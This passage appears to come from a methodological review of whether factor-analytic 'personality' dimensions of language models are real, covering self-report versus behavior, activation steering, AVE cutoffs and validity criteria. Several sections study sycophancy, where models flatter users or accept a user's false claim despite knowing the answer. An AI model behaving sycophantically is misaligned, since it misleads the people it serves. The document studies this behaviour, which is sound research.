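Measures that don't depend on raters gave similar results. Self-described verbosity correlated at .12 with words per response, .26 with the number of disclaimers, and .35 with unrequested offers of further help. Only the confidence interval for offers excluded zero, and only barely. The factor may therefore reflect the length of the answers less than a habit of adding disclaimers and offers.

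The choice of prompts might also hide a relationship, because most of the 20 prompts weren't written to bring out the particular behavior being rated. But when Contreras used only the four prompts intended for each factor, the average correlation fell to .01. The correlation for guardedness rose to .35, and the one for responsiveness fell to −.42. Neither correlation is trustworthy with so few ratings per language model, and the ratings of responsiveness on those four prompts had a reliability of about zero.

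A study that used only AI judges would have reached a different conclusion about responsiveness. Self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 but with human ratings at only .18. The difference is significant in a single test (p = .042) but not after correction for testing five factors. The correlation with the judges' ratings rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for answer length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain why it was higher. Contreras suggests that the judges and the language models they rated may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

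### Questionnaires, agents and behavioral tasks

Zhao and colleagues derived six factors from agents' behavior and compared them with the same language models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They considered four of the factors similar in content to a Big Five trait. For example, energetic agents narrate their work with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great", which resembles extraversion. But the energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at only .07. The planful factor correlated with conscientiousness at .12, and the responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −.20, where one would expect a positive correlation.

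Across all pairs of factors and traits, the correlations averaged .11 in absolute value. The reported p-values imply that about 65 language models had scores on both measures. If the two measures were unrelated, correlations across 65 models would average .10 in absolute value by chance, so the study found essentially no relationship between self-report and behavior. A weak relationship is still possible, since the confidence interval for a single correlation extends about .24 in each direction.

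The behavioral factors do predict something outside the list of features, since the planful factor correlates with task success at .38. But the share of variance a factor explains is again a poor guide to whether it predicts success. The deliberate factor explains 35% of the variance in the functional features but hardly correlates with task success.

The test would be stronger if the factor scores and the success rates came from different trajectories. An agent that is close to solving a task may have more chances to state its next step, so success could cause planning instead of the reverse. Calculating the planful score from one set of tasks and the success rate from another would remove this effect.

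In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared language models' self-reports with their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire. The tasks measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk-taking task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried a penalty and chose how many to turn over. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, then received the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

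Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Large models matched the expected direction more often (82% of cases for Qwen3 235B and 68% for GPT-4o), but only the figure for Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

These percentages are weaker evidence against self-reports than they appear. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each language model and task, using answers from three system prompts, three temperature settings and repeated runs. They also controlled for the average effects of prompt and temperature, which leaves mainly variation between runs. If a language model fills in the questionnaire in one conversation and performs the task in another, the run-to-run variation in its answers should be unrelated to the variation in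 its task behavior. The association would then go in the expected direction about half the time, even if language models that describe themselves as more agreeable were in fact more agreeable than others. Results for all 12 language models together were also inconsistent, but 12 is a very small sample for comparing models.

Another weakness of such comparisons is that the questionnaire and the behavioral test often cover different content. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this by turning each questionnaire statement into situations in which a user asks for advice, and three people checked that every situation still represented the trait. The 25 language models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness but leaned toward impulsive advice. This difference in average level could occur even if self-reports ranked the models correctly, but the researchers also found clear inconsistencies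 among models within each trait.

Models' self-descriptions predicted their behavior poorly in all of these studies, which used different questionnaires and different kinds of behavior, including advice, chat responses, psychological tasks and work with software tools. The use of traits borrowed from human psychology can't fully explain this, since Contreras derived the questionnaire items from behaviors specific to language models and got much the same result.

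### Prompting and training for a trait

Experiments can test whether behaviors assigned to the same dimension change together, most simply by instructing a language model to adopt a trait. Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to make language models agreeable. All three strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but sycophancy, which is associated with agreeableness in people, changed only weakly and inconsistently. Prompts for self-regulation also changed the self-reports but did not reliably change risk-taking.

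The self-reported traits didn't always move together either. Without a persona, language models that reported more self-regulation also reported more openness and agreeableness. With the self-regulation persona, openness and agreeableness appeared to fall. But the researchers used all six trait scores together to predict whether a persona was present, so a negative coefficient for agreeableness means it was lower than expected given the other five scores, not necessarily lower than it was without the persona.

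Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can shift several of a model's self-descriptions together. Han and colleagues compared six language models before and after this stage. Afterward, openness was about 1.5 standard deviations higher, agreeableness was about half a standard deviation higher, and neuroticism was one standard deviation lower. Self-regulation also became more strongly related to the Big Five traits. But instruction tuning trains many desirable behaviors at once, so the experiment can't show whether changing one trait would have changed the others.

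### Steering inside the language model

A more targeted method, called steering, changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations for texts that express a trait and for texts that express its opposite, then subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction associated with the trait. While the language model writes, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

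h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used steering to separate behaviors that often share a name. Sycophantic agreement means accepting a user's false claim even though the model knows the right answer. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user. The researchers compared both with genuine agreement, which means accepting a true claim. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

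| Language model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
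| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering changed mostly the intended behavior, but the main test may exaggerate how selective it was. Before steering, the models almost never agreed with false claims and always agreed with true ones, so a small increase in the tendency to agree might not have changed either rate. Steering was less selective on harder questions, where Qwen3-30B had agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. Steering sycophantic agreement still changed it 4.5 times as much as the other behaviors, and steering genuine agreement changed it 2.9 times as much.

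Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a whole and changed several of these behaviors at once. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behavior in the mixture. Behaviors may therefore change together under steering only because the researcher's examples combined them.

A sycophancy factor can also appear across language models even if flattery and false agreement have separate directions within each model. If some developers train against both behaviors and others train against neither, the two will correlate across models. The factor would then reflect the developers' choices, and steering one model to flatter less could still leave its false agreement unchanged.

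Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 language models toward and away from each Big Five trait and could analyze 13 of them. The intended trait usually changed almost linearly with steering strength. Other traits changed too, so the researchers checked whether these changes matched the pattern found in people, where agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness.

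Across 13 language models and four pairs of traits, the human pattern appeared in 24 of 52 cases, or 46%. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as expected in 10 models, and neuroticism and agreeableness moved in opposite directions in nine. Extraversion and openness matched the pattern in only four models, and neuroticism and conscientiousness in one. No model matched the pattern for all four pairs.

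To count as a match, a pair of traits had to change in the expected way when the researchers steered either trait in either direction. If each of these four results were a coin toss, only 6% of cases would match, compared with the observed 46%. But the scores came from classifiers trained on the same statements the researchers used to find the steering directions. If the statements about agreeableness and conscientiousness had similar wording, the two traits' scores could rise together without a corresponding change in behavior. The analysis also used correlations, which can be high even when the second trait changes only slightly, as long as it changes steadily.

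Steering may connect self-description and behavior better than persona prompts do, although the evidence is mixed. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), steering changed both questionnaire answers and responses to described situations. Blas and colleagues found clear patterns in open-ended responses, such as steering generally being strongest in the middle layers, but not in questionnaire answers.

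Preliminary results in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) point to a different relationship from the one Han and colleagues expected. In four small language models, the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the direction for extraversion and had little or no similarity to those for openness and conscientiousness. Similarity between directions suggests that steering one trait would affect the other, but the paper had not yet tested this.

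*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits in two language models. Steering greatly increased undesirable traits such as impoliteness but barely changed traits expected of an assistant, such as dependability. A trait that is already near its maximum can't rise much further, so the small change doesn't show that the steering direction is unrelated to the behavior. Steering away from dependability would be more informative because it would show whether related behaviors declined with it.

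The traits in these steering experiments came mostly from human psychology or everyday labels, so the results don't directly test factors found by comparing language models. To test the guardedness factor in Contreras directly, a researcher could calculate a direction from half of the factor's items, steer a language model along it and measure the behaviors described by the other half. Those behaviors should change much more than behaviors from the other four factors. The researcher would need to measure behavior in actual responses, since steering might change only how the language model describes itself.

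## Criteria for calling a dimension real

Many researchers judge a dimension by whether it explains at least 50% or 60% of the variance. The five factors in Contreras don't meet that standard even when combined. The planful factor in Zhao and colleagues explains only 43% by itself, but it meets the standard when combined with the deliberate factor. These cutoffs come from decisions that have little to do with whether a dimension exists, and random data can pass them.

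### The 50% and 60% cutoffs

The 60% figure appears in *Multivariate Data Analysis*, a textbook by Joseph Hair and colleagues, as advice on when to stop extracting factors. According to the textbook, natural scientists usually keep extracting factors until they explain 95% of the variance, while social scientists, whose data are less precise, often accept 60% or even less.

*A Meta-Analysis of Variance Accounted for and Factor Loadings* (Peterson, 2000) compared 803 factor analyses with analyses of random data that had the same general structure. The real analyses explained 56.6% of the variance on average and the random ones 50.2%, so the average random result would have passed a 50% cutoff. The average absolute loading separated the two somewhat better, at .32 for real data and .21 for random data.

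Factors extracted from random data can explain this much variance because researchers often extract many of them. If 200 people answer 20 unrelated questions, a researcher who keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 will keep nine or ten by chance, and together they will explain about 60% of the variance. The single factor in the six-item example reproduces every correlation but explains only 33%.

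### Average variance extracted

Another rule applies the 50% to the items of one factor instead of the whole table. Fornell and Larcker (1981), in *Evaluating Structural Equation Models with Unobservable Variables and Measurement Error*, proposed it for factor models that also include hypotheses about how the factors affect each other. The usual test of such hypotheses, the chi-square test, checks whether the correlations fit. Its result can improve as the items get worse, because weak correlations are easier to reproduce. Fornell and Larcker wanted a statistic that would expose bad items, and defined the average variance extracted as

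AVE = Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ² + Σψᵢ)

where λᵢ is the loading of item i and ψᵢ its unique variance. For standardized items that load on only one factor, this is the average communality of that factor's items. If it is below .50, the items contain more unique variance than variance from the factor, and Fornell and Larcker considered such a measure questionable. They called the unique part measurement error, although it also includes specific variance.

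The rule is stricter than the usual standards for reliability. Ten items that load at .6 have an AVE of only .36, but their sum has a reliability of .85. The strictness suits a researcher who has already defined a construct and wants to know whether each item is a good indicator of it, but deciding whether a dimension exists is a different objective. A follow-up article, *Structural Equation Models with Unobservable Variables and Measurement Error* (1981), argues that the choice of statistic must depend on the research objective.

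The factors in Contreras show that requiring an average variance extracted (AVE) of at least .50 is a poor test of whether a dimension is real. For single answers, the squared main loadings average .28 to .32, so all five factors fall short. For answers averaged over runs, the published alphas imply an AVE of about .45 for verbosity, .48 for guardedness and .54 to .59 for the other three factors, which therefore meet the criterion. The language models and their dispositions are the same in both calculations.

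Redundant items can also raise the AVE. This probably happens with the planful factor, whose 19 main features have squared loadings averaging .59.

Fornell and Larcker also used the AVE to test whether two factors are distinct, requiring each factor's AVE to exceed the squared correlation between them. Voorhees and colleagues recommended this test as the standard in 2016, but Rönkkö and Cho advise against it in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (2022) because distinct factors too often fail it. For example, two factors whose items all load at .6 each have an AVE of .36. If the factors correlate at .7, their squared correlation is .49 and they fail the test, even though about half of the variance in each factor is independent of the other.

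Rönkkö and Cho instead conclude that two scales measure distinct constructs if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough. In Contreras, the factor analysis gives guardedness and deference a correlation of only .09, but the language models' scores on the two scales correlate at −.64, or −.67 after correction. This is probably because many items also load weakly on the other factor, and these loadings add up when the items are averaged. The scales are still distinct by this criterion, but they are far from independent.

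### Four claims about a dimension

Researchers who call a dimension real can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the dimension summarizes how these language models differ on these items. Anyone can check this by repeating the calculation. This descriptive claim needs no comparison with chance, because even the largest component of random data accurately describes the table it came from. It does need a stated denominator, meaning the total variance of which the dimension explains a share.

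A recurrence claim is the claim that the same dimension would appear with other language models and other items. Testing it requires new items as well as new language models, because a dimension could recur in new language models simply because the questionnaire repeats the same peculiar wording.

A researcher who calls the dimension a disposition also claims that a language model's position on it predicts how the language model behaves. To support this, the researcher needs to measure behavior separately from the items. A stronger claim is that the dimension is a common cause, meaning that something in the language models produces the correlations between items. Correlations can't establish this, so the researcher needs experiments, or at least observations of how the correlations arise during training.

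These claims don't always imply one another. A sum of many small influences can predict behavior without being a common cause, and a real cause might exist only in one developer's language models. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) similarly distinguish between finding the number of factors that is approximately correct and finding the number most likely to replicate, and these numbers often differ. A small sample may favor a simple factor model that replicates well but omits weak, real factors. Contreras chose five factors partly because that solution replicated best, which is a reason to expect the five to recur but isn't evidence that there are five causes.

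### What validity standards ask for

In psychology, construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its name suggests. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), arguing that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. Researchers test the construct by deriving predictions from this network and checking them, much as in any other science.

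A failed prediction is ambiguous because the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault. When the language models' self-described guardedness failed to predict how guarded they seemed to people, the scale might not have measured guardedness, guarded self-descriptions might have had nothing to do with guarded behavior, or the 20 prompts might have given the models too few occasions to be cautious. Contreras prefers the second explanation. If a researcher always blames the experiment, no result can count against the dimension, so it helps to state in advance which result would.

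The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. They list five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, the processes people use to answer, the internal structure of the answers, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Explained variance concerns only internal structure, so even a very high share doesn't provide the other four kinds of evidence.

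Under the *Standards*, a company could validly use a verbosity score to choose a language model if the score predicted response length, whatever caused the models' scores to differ. Borsboom and colleagues reject this approach and require that an existing attribute cause the scores. The disagreement matters less once researchers say whether they are claiming that a score predicts behavior or that an existing attribute causes the score.

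A test validated in people isn't automatically valid for language models. Sühr and colleagues argued this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2025), after finding that language models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. In an earlier paper by the same group, which Contreras summarizes, this tendency shifted scores by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The expected five factors also fit poorly, even where Cronbach's alpha was acceptable.

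Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that researchers often treat a high score on a mathematics benchmark as proof of mathematical ability, although contaminated training data or wrong answer keys can distort the score. Kearns cites several recent position papers calling for benchmark developers to justify inferring ability from scores, as psychologists must.

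### Seven criteria

The table turns these requirements into tests that a dimension could fail.

| Criterion | Test | Result that counts against the dimension | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a denominator and a chance baseline | Compare the eigenvalue with random data that have one row per language model | Random data often produce an eigenvalue as large | Denominator: all; baseline: all except description |
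| Share of reliable variance | Repeat the items in several wordings and divide communality by reliability | The dimension misses most of the stable variance | Only the claim that it summarizes the items well |
| New developers | Keep the items and scoring fixed, and test language models from developers absent from the first study | The items no longer correlate | Recurrence, and any general claim about dispositions or causes |
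| New tasks, wordings and formats | Measure several dimensions in at least two ways | Scores agree more within a format than within a dimension | Recurrence, disposition, common cause |
| Removal of response style, developer and ability | Balance the items, subtract developer averages, and control for a separate measure of ability | The correlations among the items disappear | Any claim that the dimension is a separate trait |
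| Prediction of new behavior | Fix the scores, then measure behavior with new prompts | Developer and ability alone predict the behavior equally well | Disposition |
| Joint movement under intervention | Shift the proposed cause and measure behaviors that played no part in finding it | Those behaviors don't shift together | Common cause |

A low share of reliable variance only limits how much of the items' variance a researcher can say the dimension covers. It isn't evidence against the dimension's recurrence, its predictive value or a common cause.

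#### New developers

A researcher can test whether a factor recurs by applying the original items and scoring to new language models. This is much more practical than repeating the factor analysis and calculating congruence, because it requires no new estimates of loadings. With only a few dozen language models, even a real factor often fails the congruence test. Suppose someone gives the 19 verbosity items to 15 language models from new developers. If the items were unrelated, alpha would exceed about .42 only one time in 20. An alpha near the original .940 would be good evidence that the items still belong together, and an alpha near zero would be strong evidence against this.

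The test would take little work because Contreras has released the items and the scoring code. It would also need more reversed items to rule out a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

Zhao and colleagues have data for a similar test. They set aside 49 of 129 language models because their trajectories covered only one kind of task. Researchers can't use these models to measure consistency across tasks, but they could use them to check whether the planful features still correlate in models left out of the original analysis.

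#### New tasks, wordings and formats

Campbell and Fiske's check is still the most demanding test of whether a dimension depends on its format. It compares agreement on one trait across methods with agreement between different traits within a method. Rönkkö and Cho restate two further requirements. Across different methods, measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, and the pattern of correlations between traits should be similar for every method.

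In Contreras, where the two methods are self-description and human ratings, responsiveness clearly fails the comparison within a method. Self-described responsiveness correlates at .18 with rated responsiveness but at −.63 with self-described boldness. Guardedness also fails. Verbosity passes because its self-described scores correlate at .40 with the ratings and at most .28, in absolute value, with the other self-report scales. With 25 language models, though, the difference between .40 and .28 is well within sampling error.

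Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison of this kind for ability. The median correlation is .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. The gap would probably be bigger if the categories measured largely separate abilities. But the wide range of release dates that Epoch AI warns about could raise both correlations and hide separate abilities.

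#### Response style, developer and ability

Subtracting developer averages isn't feasible in Contreras. Thirteen of the 17 developers contributed only one language model each, and those models' scores would all become zero. The other 12 models would provide only eight independent differences.

Differences between the 11 developers account for about half of the variance in the 78 planful scores published by Zhao and colleagues, compared with the 13% expected if the developers' language models were random draws from the same pool. The other half lies within developers. Anthropic's language models, for example, range from −0.96 to 1.98. The planful factor therefore reflects more than which developer made a model, although only a new factor analysis could show whether the features still form one factor once the differences between developers are subtracted.

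Controls can also remove too much variance. The first component in Plisiecki and colleagues has an absolute correlation of .910 with scores from the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire about presenting oneself favorably, so controlling for those scores would remove 83% of the component's variance. This doesn't show that the component is social desirability, because controlling for an empathy questionnaire, whose correlation with the component is .946, would remove 89%. Each of the 45 scores contains so much of the component that none can serve as an independent control.

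Changing the question format can help test whether a dimension only reflects a tendency to give socially desirable answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a forced-choice format in which a language model rates how strongly it prefers one statement over another matched for desirability. If a dimension reappears in this format, that tendency is unlikely to explain it.

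Controlling for the size of language models can substantially change which ability factors an analysis finds. In scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for size. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns fitted a factor model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores.

#### Prediction of new behavior

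A useful prediction has to be more accurate than a researcher's guess without the dimension. If a language model's developer and general ability predict how often it refuses requests, a guardedness score is useful only if it improves on that prediction. The comparison must also use behavior that didn't contribute to the score, because a factor always predicts the items it came from to some extent.

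Kearns's study illustrates why explained variance is a bad substitute for this test. The abilities Kearns identified predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method based on principal components, which maximize explained variance.

#### Joint movement under intervention

If a common cause produces several behaviors, shifting the cause should move each behavior in proportion to its loading. Shifting the cause by one standard deviation would move a behavior with a loading of .8 by .8 standard deviations, and one with a loading of .4 by .4. But changing one of the behaviors directly, for example with a system prompt that forbids disclaimers, should not change the others.

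Under mutualism, by contrast, training that directly raises one ability also raises the others, but by less. In the earlier example, where four abilities each help the others at a strength of .12, the other three each rise by about a sixth as much. Under Thomson's theory of many small influences, changing one influence changes only the behaviors that share it.

To establish that several behaviors of a language model have a common cause, a researcher would have to show both that steering the model along one direction changes all of them and that changing any one of them leaves the others unchanged. These two experiments are hard to separate in practice, because training a model to drop its disclaimers, for example, might also change whatever caused them.

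### Verdicts on four published dimensions

The next table applies the criteria to the verbosity factor in Contreras, the planful factor in Zhao and colleagues, the first principal component in Plisiecki and colleagues, and the second principal component of Epoch AI's benchmark scores. "Failed" means that a dimension didn't pass a test, though it may still exist. "Untested" means that the reported results don't show whether it would pass.

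| Criterion | Verbosity (Contreras) | Planful (Zhao and colleagues) | First component (Plisiecki and colleagues) | Second component (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | Untested for this factor alone (4.9%); the five together exceed chance | Met: 43%, against 8.5% for noise | Met: 47.1%, against 8.4% for noise | Failed: only borderline |
| Share of reliable variance | Untested | Met for the 31 screened features, whose averages contain little noise | Untested | Untested |
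| New developers | Failed: congruence of .611 without OpenAI | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| New tasks, wordings and formats | Failed: statements and scenarios disagree | Met across tasks; untested with another annotator | Met across questionnaires; untested outside self-report | Untested |
| Removal of response style, developer and ability | Untested | Untested | Untested | Met for ability; untested for developer |
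| Prediction of new behavior | Failed: r = .40 with human ratings, but the interval includes zero | Untested on separate trajectories; r = .38 with success on the same ones | Untested | Untested |
| Joint movement under intervention | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

None of the four has been tested successfully on new developers, so none fully supports even a recurrence claim. Planful comes closest, because it stayed nearly the same whichever kind of task Zhao and colleagues left out. Its main weakness is the labeling. GPT-OSS-120B and the person who checked its labels reached a pooled kappa of only .30 across all ten groups of actions. The case for planful would be much stronger if a second annotator, preferably from another developer, produced the same factor.

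The verdict on verbosity may be harsher than the evidence warrants, because Contreras ran more of these tests than the other researchers did. Verbosity's failure when OpenAI's models are excluded may come from one unusual language model, and its statements and scenarios might agree more closely than the average suggests. It would be unfair to rank verbosity below dimensions that nobody has compared with behavior.

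The component that Plisiecki and colleagues report appears in questionnaires on very different subjects, with answer scales ranging from yes or no to 0–10, so it probably doesn't depend on any one questionnaire or answer scale. But all the questionnaires rely on self-description, so the component may not correspond to anything in how language models behave.

Epoch AI's second component has the least support as a general dimension. Seven benchmarks account for about 81% of its squared weights. The random data used for comparison had the same shape as the real data, but unless they also had missing scores filled in the same way, the baseline was too low and the borderline result is weaker than it looks. The component may well describe correctly how Claude models differed from OpenAI's at the time. Newer language models from both companies offer an easy test, since the analysis did not use their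 benchmark scores.

The share of variance a dimension explains doesn't predict these verdicts well. A larger share helps a dimension exceed the chance baseline, but the component that explains 47.1% and the one that barely exceeds noise are missing the same tests. Of the 28 cells, 18 are untested. Research on people has a similar gap. MacKenzie et al. (2011) note that the proportion of studies reporting evidence of construct validity had fallen, despite many articles explaining how to collect it.

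### Reporting a low share

A researcher could accurately report the result in Contreras as follows: "Five factors explain 31.2% of the variance in single answers by 25 language models to 240 statements about themselves. They would explain roughly 17% to 22% if the statements were unrelated and single answers had a reliability of .5 to .7. The factors recurred in new runs, but we have not tested them in new language models, and they did not reliably predict human ratings of behavior."

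"Language models have five personality traits that explain a third of their behavior" would overstate the findings. The study factor-analyzed self-descriptions, not behavior. The percentage refers to differences among answers, so it doesn't measure how much of any one language model's behavior the factors explain. The claim also generalizes to all language models from a pattern among 25.
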